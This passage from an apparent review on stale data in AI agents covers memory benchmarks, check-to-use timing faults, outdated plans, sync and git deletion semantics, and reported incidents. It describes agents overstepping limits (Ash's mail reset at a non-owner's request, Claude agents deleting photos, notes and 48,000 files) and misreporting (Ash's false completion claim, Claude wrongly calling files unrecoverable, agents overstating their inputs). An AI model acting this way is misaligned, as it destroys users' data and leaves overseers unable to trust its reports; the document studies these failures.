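- A state resolution question asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
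- A premise resistance question takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An implicit policy adaptation question asks for help that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for this week, and mentions neither remark.

A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The best model in the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the benchmark's code repository, later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 28.3%. The table averages scores from the two halves of the benchmark.

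| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the old premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

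Gemini usually recognised a change when asked about it directly, but usually went along with a request that assumed the old state. It did worse when it had to infer that a change to one fact also changed another, and its score on the direct question fell from 92% to 69%.

LightMem, an existing memory system, often retrieved the new remark but didn't use it. For questions with a false premise, it retrieved the new remark among its 20 memories in 77.5% of cases, and answered wrongly in 99% of those. The problem began when LightMem stored the remark. It looked up the three most closely related memories, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories for an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store.

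CUPMem, the fix Chao and colleagues propose, makes this decision when new information arrives. A model reviews the older memories that could be affected, including those on related topics, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or record that the current state is unknown. Later answers can use only memories that are still valid. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting premises. CUPMem scored 37.5% on acting on a change, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

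Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest why acting is harder to repair. A list of weekend outings in Seattle assumes the user lives there but never says so, so a checker that goes through the claims in a draft won't find that assumption. The checkers they tested found 44 to 100% of outdated premises for direct and premise questions, but 6 to 38% for open-ended requests. Their own system, StateAuditor, starts from a list of what has changed and checks whether the draft fits each new value. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, it scored 73.6% on the full benchmark, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version.

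*TRACE* (2026) describes a system for managing memory among several agents and reports scores of about 90% with a Gemini model on two groups of the harder scenarios. Its static baseline already scored 70 to 78% on those groups, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the harder half of the benchmark in the original study. The two set-ups evidently differ, so the figures don't show how much progress TRACE represents.

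STALE is also a harder test than most changes to stored data would be, because nobody tells the assistant that the old fact is wrong. When a clerk changes an address in a database, by contrast, the new value is explicit. Some of STALE's hints are weak. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark counts this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

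An agent may not use the latest value even when its memory system provides it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested tool-using agents on tasks in which a stored value had changed. In 55 episodes from the hardest tasks, the memory system gave the agent the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. Outdated records significantly harmed one of the memory systems, while contradictory or irrelevant records had small effects.

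### The gap between checking and acting

An agent that reads the right copy and uses what it reads can still act on stale data, because the data can change between the read and the action. For example, it may check that a meeting room is free, think for a few seconds, and then book the room after somebody else has taken it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for tasks where data could go stale between tool calls in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They labelled by hand the 66 tasks that required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed hadn't changed. A fault is possible in these tasks, but the study doesn't measure how often one would occur in normal use.

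Three defences were tested with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences of tool calls reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one tool reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to generate text in between.

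With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs. The 12% looks low given that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably includes only runs the monitor flagged, since a monitor that detects 14% of the vulnerable sequences would flag about 12% of all runs.

How much a gap matters depends on its length and on how often the data changes. If changes arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance of at least one in a gap of length *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For a record that changes once an hour on average, the chance is about 0.05% for a gap of 1.7 seconds and 28% if the agent read the record 20 minutes earlier. Short gaps matter mainly when changes are very frequent or when an attacker can choose the moment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on this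 fault. It notes that the second showed attackers could exploit it in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared natural and deliberate timing on a PostgreSQL database. They used 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting a file that nothing refers to. A scripted program took the place of the agent, and a second program changed the data. When the researchers placed each change exactly between the check and the write, the scripted program carried out all 1,600 actions that a change had made unsafe, just as it did without a check.

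The result was very different when changes arrived at random. With 16 programs writing to the database and a 0.3-second pause for the agent to "think", 66% of writes without a check were unsafe. When the program checked again immediately before writing, none were. Across all the loads tested, the highest rate of unsafe writes with a check was 0.2%. An agent that rereads a record just before changing it therefore avoids nearly all accidental faults of this kind, as long as it reads from the copy it is about to change. To prevent the rest, the database has to test the condition as part of the write itself.

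Some changes make an agent's earlier read out of date without making its next action unsafe. Suppose an agent has read that a snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it to live use. The agent should stop if a later test marks the snapshot as failed, but it can still safely promote the snapshot if someone has only added an entry to its audit record. In the forced-timing tests, refusing to write whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of the harmless cases.

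### Plans that outlive their data

An agent can read the newest version of every document and still act on an outdated decision, because updating the data doesn't update the plans based on it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planning agent that writes a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement, which includes the cancellation, and the latest plan, which nobody has replaced. It follows the plan and ships the order.

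Chen and colleagues distinguish two properties of an action. For each input *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the version the plan was based on, *C*(*x*) the version the acting agent now holds, and *H*(*x*) the current version at the source. The action is observation-current if *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input, and derivation-current if *F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input. In the shipping example, the acting agent holds requirement 4, which is current, but the action is not derivation-current because the plan was based on requirement 3.

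The researchers first ran 30 workflows without checks. Only 3 of the acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on one. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan. The researchers chose this measure after looking at the runs and treat the result as motivation for a controlled test.

In the controlled test, researchers changed one requirement after the plan was complete. PlanFence, the system they built, stores the exact versions of each plan's inputs. Before an important action, it checks the source of each input for the current version. If any input has changed, PlanFence requests a new plan, and if the new plan also fails the check, it blocks the action. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks. Agents that only refreshed their data completed none, but the comparison favored PlanFence because those agents refreshed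 the data after choosing the action.

A fairer comparison let the agent refresh its data before choosing an action. The agent adapted its action in 28 of 30 tasks, which suggests that models can usually revise a plan when they see the new requirement in time. Yet none of those tasks succeeded either, because another agent that audited the work still had the old data and undid the correct action.

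PlanFence works only if the application records which inputs went into each plan. In a test where a plan's inputs changed twice a second while the agent took two seconds to replan, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions.

When one agent hands a plan to another, the record of which data versions the plan relied on is easily lost. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that works out what an agent has read from a log of its session. Chen and colleagues found that its checker caught all 30 changes when the same session had made the plan, but none of 30 after a handoff, because the new session's log didn't contain the old reads. When they supplied the missing versions, it again caught all 30. Asking agents what they used is a poor substitute for recorded versions. In tests of S-Bus with GPT-4o-mini, agents overstated which stored items they had used by 32%, as judged by two language models.

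Recomputing every conclusion that depended on a changed fact would be safe but wasteful, because some conclusions still hold. If the free-shipping threshold falls from 100 to 80, an order of 60 still doesn't qualify. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated supply-chain assistant that stored its yes-or-no conclusions and reused them. When they corrected a wrong fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the old conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

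Chae and colleagues asked a language model to record which memories materially supported each new conclusion. When a fact was corrected, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on it needed repair. For the longest chains of reasoning, the records covered only about half of the dependent conclusions, but they still led to 95 to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair. Random records with the same number of links led to about two-thirds. The model had nearly always recorded a set of facts that was enough by itself to guarantee the conclusion. As long as those facts stay the same, changes to other facts can't make the conclusion wrong.

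### Several agents sharing files

When several agents work on the same files, each agent's context is a private cache, and every edit by one agent can make the others' copies stale. Computer processors have the same problem, since each core keeps its own copy of data from main memory. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a standard hardware solution called MESI, after the four states a copy can be in:

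- Modified: this agent has changed the file and holds the only valid copy.
- Exclusive: this agent holds the only copy and hasn't changed it.
- Shared: several agents may hold valid copies.
- Invalid: another agent has changed the file, so this agent must fetch it again before using it.

When one agent writes to a file, the system marks the other agents' copies invalid, and each agent fetches the new version only when it needs it. Many current systems instead send the whole file to every agent at every step, which uses *nSd* tokens for *n* agents, *S* steps and a file of *d* tokens. Parakhin proves that invalidation reduces this by a factor of at least *S*/(*n* + *W*), where *W* is the number of writes and *S* is greater than *n* + *W*. For 5 agents, 50 steps, 5 writes and a file of 8,192 tokens, the total falls from 2,048,000 tokens to at most 409,600.

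In simulations, the saving was 95% when the number of writes was 5% of the number of steps, and 84% when it was 50%. The simulations used no language model, so they measured the saving but not the quality of the agents' work. The system also lets an agent keep using a stale copy for up to a fixed number of steps.

The comparison with hardware is imperfect because a processor can't read an invalid copy by mistake, but a model can still see the old file in its prompt after the system has marked it invalid. The harness would also have to remove or correct that text, as Concord does for a single agent. Concord's index can include observations held by several agents, but its developers haven't tested this.

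Databases often avoid conflicts between readers and writers by keeping several versions of each item, so that a reader sees all the data as it was at one moment. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes this method as feasible for agents but resource-intensive, because the system must keep the old versions for as long as the model takes to respond. The method would ensure that the files an agent reads are consistent with one another, but all of them could be out of date by the time the agent acts.

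### Tests with real replicas and caches

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent connected to a running database replica or cache recognises that the data is out of date. The evidence on both kinds of stale read is therefore indirect.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live memory service in which new entries take about one second to appear in search results. In 200 cases, the service never returned an old and a new version of a fact as if both were current. However, the test waited 20 seconds after each write, so the result does not cover an agent that searches within the first second.

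Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing stale replica reads, but their PostgreSQL test used a single database server with no replica. In a separate experiment, they gave language models text that represented a read from a lagging replica. The models had proposed an action that a later change made unsafe. The system blocked the action and notified the model, which could then give up or try again, and trying again was always wrong.

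| Notice to the model | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed; data from a replica | 48.2% |
| The version has changed; data from the authoritative copy | 26.6% |
| A condition for the action failed; authoritative data | 5.2% |
| The specific condition that failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

With the replica's data, the models received a record that still seemed to permit the action, along with a notice that the record had changed. A careful agent could have inferred that the replica was behind, but the models retried nearly half the time. Authoritative data cut the retry rate from 26.9% to 1.2% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 96.5% to 86.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. All four models had only about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle the conflict better.

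Larger models were no better at detecting the problem before the block. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its proposed action. Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, like the small models, were about as confident in unsafe actions as in safe ones. The models could not see the change, so their confidence could not have reflected it.

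## Which other copies a write or deletion reaches

An agent can read the right copy and still be wrong about what its next command will change. The reach of a write or deletion is the set of copies it alters, immediately or after a delay. An agent overestimates the reach if it edits an exported file and assumes the customer's record is now correct. It can also underestimate the reach, for example by deleting files on one laptop without expecting them to disappear from every device the family owns.

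Overestimating which copies a command reaches usually makes the action futile, while underestimating it usually makes a deletion destructive. An action can be both futile and destructive if the agent gives up something valuable for a result that its command can't produce.

### The email that stayed in the mailbox

An agent named Ash did this in February 2026, during a two-week study in which Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers try to break a group of agents. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had its own virtual machine, a shell, and accounts on Discord and Proton Mail. Its browser tool didn't work with Proton's website, so Ash read and sent mail through Eppie, a command-line mail program. Its owner, Chris, had needed a lot of time and a second AI assistant to get this working.

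1. Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password that she had sent by email. Ash agreed.
2. Ash then mentioned on Discord that there was a secret, without giving the password. Shapira asked it to delete the email.
3. Ash went through Eppie's commands, found none for deleting a message, and offered four other options.
4. Shapira asked for one of them, a reset of the whole account. Ash kept looking for alternatives, then described the reset as "nuclear" and asked whether she wanted it. She said yes, Ash asked again, and she said yes again.
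5. Ash ran the reset and announced that it was complete. It could no longer use its email.
6. Chris looked at the mailbox on Proton's website and found the message still there. He had to reinstall the mail program by hand.

The message existed in at least three places: Shapira's sent folder at Gmail, the mailbox on Proton's servers, and Eppie's local database on Ash's machine. The Proton mailbox was the authoritative copy for mail that Ash had received, and only one of Ash's four options could have removed the message from that mailbox.

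| Option | Copy it acts on | Could it remove the message from Proton? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the account in Eppie | Eppie's local data | No |
| Stop syncing the message and ignore it | None | No |
| Try the browser again | The Proton mailbox | Yes, if the login worked |
| Ask Shapira to delete it from her sent folder | Her copy at Gmail | No |

Ash called the last option the cleanest solution and noted that the browser had been unreliable. It also told Shapira that a reset "would delete ALL emails, not just one". Ash wrote this before the reset, so it is good evidence of a false belief. Ash made the same mistake about two different copies, so it probably wasn't a slip of wording.

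The mistake is understandable. In many mail programs, deleting a message also deletes it on the server, but removing the account clears only the local copy. A command called "reset" could plausibly do either. Eppie's documentation describes a command that resets the application and "erases all its data". "Its" refers to the application, but a quick reader might think it refers to the account. ClawHub's *Eppie Email CLI*, a guide written for agents, is clearer and refers to resetting "the local vault".

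Ash expected the reset to destroy more than it did. The emails on the server survived, but Ash lost its working mail setup, which was its only way to view the mailbox. It could therefore no longer check whether the server's copy was gone, or test its own announcement. Even deleting the message at Proton might not have removed every trace of the password, because Ash had read the email and its text may have remained in the agent's context or notes.

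The false belief was one of several causes. If Eppie had offered a delete command, Ash would probably have used it and the reset would never have come up. Shapira also kept pushing after Ash had offered milder options, and she approved the reset twice although the mail setup belonged to Chris. An agent that checked with its owner before destroying his property would have stopped to ask Chris, whatever it believed about the mailbox. The installation also made such requests easy. In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues say they hadn't followed the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

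Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the reset, so we can't tell from this case how much of the blame belongs to the location error. But that error explains why Ash's two requests for confirmation didn't help. Ash asked whether Shapira accepted the consequences of the reset, and she did, but Ash never mentioned that the email might survive it. With a correct model of where the email was stored, Ash could have told her that only someone with access to the Proton mailbox could delete it, and suggested that she ask Chris or change the password.

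Shapira and colleagues compare the incident to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of representing what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. They write that Ash failed to realise its owner would lose the use of the mail. That may be so, but Ash's repeated warnings show that it expected a serious loss. Its clearer failure was that it didn't know what the reset would leave unchanged.

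### How a deletion passes through a synced folder

In a synced folder, agents can make the opposite mistake and treat a deletion as local when it isn't. A typical sync program compares the files on a laptop with those in the cloud. If a file is in the cloud but not on the laptop, either somebody deleted it on the laptop or somebody has just added it from another device. The program distinguishes the two cases by checking a record of the files that both sides had when they last matched.

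| In the last agreed record? | On the laptop? | In the cloud? | What the program infers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Somebody deleted it on the laptop | Deletes it in the cloud |
| No | No | Yes | It is new in the cloud | Downloads it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Somebody deleted it elsewhere | Deletes it on the laptop |
| No | Yes | No | It is new on the laptop | Uploads it |

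The sync program has no record of why a file disappeared, so it handles a deletion by an agent's `rm` command, which bypasses the trash, the same way as a person's deliberate deletion. Moving a file out of the synced folder also removes it from the cloud and every other device, though the laptop keeps it in its new location. If the folder is shared, the other members usually lose the file too.

A folder's path often doesn't show whether the folder is synced. On a Mac, iCloud can sync the Desktop and Documents folders without changing their paths, so an agent that lists `~/Desktop` sees what looks like an ordinary local folder. To learn whether it is synced, the agent would have to check the sync settings or ask the user.

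Many services also use placeholder files, which show a name, date and size in the local folder but leave their contents in the cloud until somebody opens them. OneDrive calls this Files On-Demand, and iCloud, Dropbox and Google Drive have equivalents. An ordinary synced file is stored in full both locally and in the cloud, but the only full copy of a placeholder file may be in the cloud. Deleting the placeholder makes the sync program delete that copy too.

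Suppose a laptop is nearly full and its user asks an agent to free up some space. The agent lists the files by size and finds a 40-gigabyte video at the top. If the video is a placeholder, the listing can still show 40 gigabytes although the file takes up almost nothing on the disk. Deleting it would free no space, and it would remove the video from the cloud. On Linux and macOS, `ls -l` prints a file's nominal size, while `du` prints the space it occupies, so a large difference between the two is a warning sign. (Some ordinary files also have large gaps between the two figures.)

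The safe way to free space is to turn a local file back into a placeholder. Sync services offer this under names such as "Free up space" or "Remove Download", and on Windows the command `attrib +U -P` does it for a OneDrive file. Both this command and `del` remove the file's contents from the laptop, but `del` also removes them from the cloud.

Mirroring commands can spread deletions without any cloud service. The copying program `rsync`, when run with `--delete`, deletes everything in the destination that the source lacks. If the source folder is empty because a drive failed to mount, the command empties the destination.

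### Photos on iCloud and lecture notes on Dropbox

In February 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he gave it permission to delete temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos spanning 15 years. The agent had deleted them through the terminal, so they weren't in the trash. They weren't in iCloud either because, according to Davidov's account in dev.ua and elsewhere, it had already synced the new folder structure.

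Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restores files deleted in the last 30 days, and he got the photos back. The published accounts all rest on his own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as an allegation. However, he also posted a screenshot of the agent's admission. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent as saying that its script ran `rm -rf` on the existing photos folder, which it had mistaken for "a separate empty folder".

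The agent's first error was therefore about which folder it was deleting. Nothing in the reports indicates that it had any belief about iCloud. An agent that knew the desktop was synced might still have run the command, because deleting an empty folder is harmless on every device. Sync made the loss larger because the deletion on the laptop also removed the iCloud copy, which would otherwise have survived. Under the earlier rule, which favours a check when *pL* exceeds *c*, this increase in *L* makes a check worthwhile at a much lower chance of error.

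A suitable check would have taken no extra work here. The command `rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise reports an error, so if an agent uses it on a folder it wrongly believes is empty, the files survive.

In November 2026, Claude wrongly told William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, that files it had deleted could not be restored. Baude had asked it to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces Claude's message in Polish. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, a synced service.

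This time Claude overestimated the reach of its deletion, reporting that no copy was left when Dropbox still had one. The reports don't say whether Baude restored the files from Dropbox's store of deleted files or from a copy that the deletion had not yet reached. Either way, a user who believed the message could have stopped looking, and services usually keep deleted files only for a limited time. After an accidental deletion, an agent can help by listing the places where copies might survive and saying which ones it has checked.

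On a single computer, a link between folders can extend a deletion from one to the other. A Windows junction makes one folder appear inside another, although its files are stored elsewhere. Deleting the junction itself leaves those files alone, but a program that follows it and deletes everything it finds will destroy files outside the folder it was cleaning. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives this as the cause of a loss in September 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the agent was Claude Code and that it took little more than 100 seconds. A person watching would have had little chance to understand what was happening and stop it.

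### Local history, remote history and untracked files in git

Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, makes both kinds of error easy because one command can affect a project's files in different ways. A git project on a laptop contains the current files and a local history of saved versions, called commits. A server such as GitHub usually has another copy of the history, called the remote. Commits move between the two only when somebody pushes them to the remote or fetches them from it. Git also leaves some files out of the history. These untracked files often include passwords, local settings and data that programmers don't want to publish, and the laptop may have the only copy.

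The table shows the usual effects of five actions. An unpushed commit is one that exists only in the local history.

| Action | Uncommitted edits to tracked files | Untracked files | Unpushed commits | Remote history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Lost | Kept | Kept | No change |
| `git clean -fd` | Kept | Lost, except files git is set to ignore | Kept | No change |
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | Lost | Kept, unless they are in the way of tracked files | Removed from the branch but recoverable for a time | No change |
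| `git push --force` | Kept | Kept | Kept and uploaded | The branch loses any commits that the laptop's version lacks |
| Deleting the project folder | Lost | Lost | Lost | No change |

The belief that "git has a copy" is thus true of only some files in the folder. If an agent deletes a project folder and downloads it again from the remote, it gets back everything anyone pushed, but not unpushed work or untracked files, such as one containing the database password. Before deleting the folder, the agent can run `git status --ignored` to list untracked and ignored files, and compare the local branches with the remote to find unpushed commits.

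`origin/main` is the laptop's record of where the remote branch was when the laptop last contacted the server, although the name looks like an address on the server. `git status` compares the local branch with that record, so it can report that the branch is up to date even if a colleague has since pushed ten commits. To check against the server's current state, an agent has to run `git fetch` first.

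A commit changes only the local history, so an agent that commits a bug fix and reports that the team can now use it has overestimated the commit's reach. Deletions can also miss copies. If a programmer commits a password by mistake, deleting the file in a new commit leaves the password in earlier commits. Rewriting the local history leaves it on the remote, and force-pushing the rewritten history still leaves it in the copies colleagues have already downloaded. As with Ash's email, changing the password is more reliable than trying to reach every copy.

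The danger with `git push --force` is underestimating its reach. It often appears in advice about fixing a messy local history, but it overwrites the remote branch, including other people's commits. Using `--force-with-lease` instead blocks the push if the remote branch no longer matches the local record of it. This protection fails if a program has fetched the new commits in the background, because the local record is then up to date even though nobody has looked at the commits.

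### A single write with hidden effects

A write can also change other records in the same database. The simplest case is a cascading deletion, in which removing a customer automatically removes the customer's orders. Business software has more elaborate rules that update related records whenever certain fields change. These records aren't copies of one another, but an agent still has to work out which ones its write will affect.

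World of Workflows, the ServiceNow benchmark introduced earlier, tests this with workflows and business rules whose effects mostly don't appear in the tool's reply. Gupta and colleagues wrote 234 tasks in four groups:

- In 50 agentic tasks, the agent has to reach a goal without breaking a stated rule. These take about 13 actions on average.
- In 50 constraint tasks, the model receives a finished sequence of actions and has to identify the rule that was broken and the action responsible.
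- In 67 audit prediction tasks, it receives actions and has to predict the changes in the database.
- In 67 action prediction tasks, it receives the changes and has to infer the actions.

One example combines two workflows. The first lowers a user's security clearance by one level if an assignment leaves the user with more than three assets, such as laptops. When a user's clearance changes, the second takes away any asset that requires a higher level. The agent has also been told not to give an asset to anyone whose clearance is too low for it.

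Suppose user X has clearance level 3 and three assets, A, B and C, that require only level 1. The agent has to assign X two more assets, D and E, which both require level 3.

| Event | X's assets afterwards | X's clearance | What the tool's reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | 3 | |
| The agent assigns D | A, B, C, D | 3 | Success |
| The first workflow lowers X's clearance | A, B, C, D | 2 | Nothing |
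| The second workflow removes D | A, B, C | 2 | Nothing |
| The agent assigns E, breaking the rule | A, B, C, E | 2 | Success |
| The first workflow lowers X's clearance again | A, B, C, E | 1 | Nothing |
| The second workflow removes E | A, B, C | 1 | Nothing |

X now has neither asset and has lost two levels of clearance, but the agent has received two success messages and has reason to report that X has both assets. The agent broke the rule only when it assigned E, relying on a clearance level that its own earlier action had changed.

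### What the audit logs changed

Gupta and colleagues ran the agentic tasks twice, once showing the agents only the tools' replies and once also giving them an audit log after each action. The log listed every relevant change with its table, column, old value and new value. In the example, it would have shown X's clearance falling from 3 to 2 before the agent assigned E.

| Model | Goal reached, replies only | Goal reached, with logs | Goal reached and no rule broken, replies only | Goal reached and no rule broken, with logs |
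|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The paper describes this as an up to sevenfold rise in task success. That matches GPT-5.1's rise from 2% to 14% under the stricter measure, which also requires the agent to obey the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose slightly more, by a factor of 7.5. No model doubled its score on the measure that only requires reaching the goal.

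The large multiples also come from very low starting points. GPT-5.1 went from one fully successful task out of 50 to seven. The 50 tasks are five variations on each of ten templates, so the six extra successes could come mostly from one or two kinds of problem. The combined totals for the four models are steadier. Out of 200 runs in each condition, the number that reached the goal rose from 59 to 84, and the number that did so without breaking a rule rose from 10 to 37.

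The number of runs that reached the goal but broke a rule fell only from 49 to 47. The logs helped agents complete more tasks within the rules, but more than half of the completed tasks still involved a violation, even though the agent's context contained a record of its effects. Gupta and colleagues observed that agents generally did not try to reverse violations. Some tasks could not be completed within the rules, and agents were told to report these, but no model correctly identified one.

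The constraint tasks test reasoning more directly, because the model only has to analyse actions that have already happened. With the tools' replies alone, the four models tested scored between 4% and about 6%. With the logs, GPT-5.1 scored 42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%, OpenAI's o3 31% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 24%. Missing information clearly explains much of the difference, since nobody can identify a violation that the replies don't show.

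Once models had the logs, they struggled instead to follow a long chain of changes. On single trajectories, they scored 70 to 80% with logs and 10 to 20% without. They did much worse when several violations were combined. The average input grew from 53,000 tokens for a single violation to 109,000 for a combination, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of the relevant details in the longer text. The researchers saw a similar problem in the agentic tasks, where agents failed to keep track of the current state of users and incidents as the log grew.

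However, some failures with logs may come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. The log showed agents the effects of an action only after it happened, and never the rules behind them. In the example, an agent with the log could avoid assigning E, but it couldn't have known beforehand that assigning D would make X lose a clearance level. Telling agents the relevant workflow rules in advance would show how much of the remaining failure comes from this gap, but the published comparison has no such condition.

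The agents could have found some of the missing information themselves. They had 108 tools, including some for looking up users and searching tables. An agent could have learned the key fact, X's new clearance, without an audit log by reading X's record after the first assignment, as long as the workflow had finished by then. The score with replies only therefore reflects both what the replies left out and the agents' failure to look for it.

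### Predicting the effects in advance

The audit prediction tasks come closest to measuring what a model expects a write to reach. One score compares the set of changes the model predicted, *P*, with the set that actually occurred, *A*:

score = |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*P* ∪ *A*|

If an action causes 40 changes and a model predicts 10, of which 8 are right, the score is 8/42, or 19%, where 42 is the 40 actual changes plus the 2 wrong predictions. This is close to the models' actual averages, which were 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 and Claude predicted far too few changes. Gemini predicted roughly the right number, so its similar score means many of its predictions were wrong.

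The models did better in areas that work similarly in many organisations. All three scored above 50% for actions that manage user accounts, but poorly for the knowledge base and the item catalogue. This suggests they relied on general knowledge of how such software behaves.

Models did better when reasoning backwards. Given the changes, they named the right tool 78 to 82% of the time, but got the whole action right, including its parameters, only 18 to 28% of the time. Many parameter errors involved identifiers. According to the paper's detailed analysis, the 73.5% figure given earlier for confused names covers only wrong user identifiers. For incidents, the models gave the readable incident number in 91.2% of the failures. An agent that makes such an error may well have picked the right record and only got its identifier wrong.

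The logs also have practical drawbacks. They raised the average cost per task from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many companies restrict access to audit logs or turn them off to save money. Even in the experiment, the logs were incomplete, because Gupta and colleagues removed some system tables in which a single action could cause hundreds of changes.

The figures also come from tasks that experts designed as traps, on one platform, so they don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones could plausibly do better at following long logs and recognising impossible tasks. But even a stronger model won't see a change that the tool's reply leaves out, unless it reads the affected records after each write or somebody has told it which workflows the write will trigger.

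## Names, paths and credentials that point to the wrong store

An agent that knows replicas lag, synced folders pass on deletions and a snapshot can disappear with its disk can still destroy the wrong data if it is mistaken about what a name refers to. Other software resolves the paths, variables, connection strings and tokens in a command, so the agent can write the name it intended and still reach data it did not mean to touch.

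The evidence comes almost entirely from accidents. Most accounts rest on one user's post, and nobody publishes the times a name resolved as expected, so the cases show how these errors happen but not how often.

### What Terraform records in its state file

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources, such as networks, servers and databases, to match configuration files written by an engineer. It records the identifier of each resource it creates in a separate state file, which by default is on the engineer's own computer. The state file describes only what Terraform has recorded, although Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* calls it a full description of the setup. Terraform looks up the current condition of each resource in the file, but it doesn't search the cloud account for others.

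Three commands depend on this record. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources in the state file. The same command can do very different things depending on which state file is in the folder. In the table, the configuration describes an existing production site and a few new resources.

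| Contents of the state file | What `plan` proposes | What `destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Creating everything, including a second copy of production | Nothing |
| Some newly created duplicates | Creating the rest of the second copy | The duplicates |
| The production resources | Creating the few new resources | Production |

### How a clean-up reached the DataTalks.Club database

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev encountered all three cases in the table in about an hour. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free programming courses, and was using Claude Code to set up a second site on Amazon's cloud, AWS. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude advised keeping the two sites separate, but he put them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

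He was working on a new laptop, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission prompts and had started creating them before he took in the number. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources, which shows that the agent could tell Terraform's record apart from the resources themselves.

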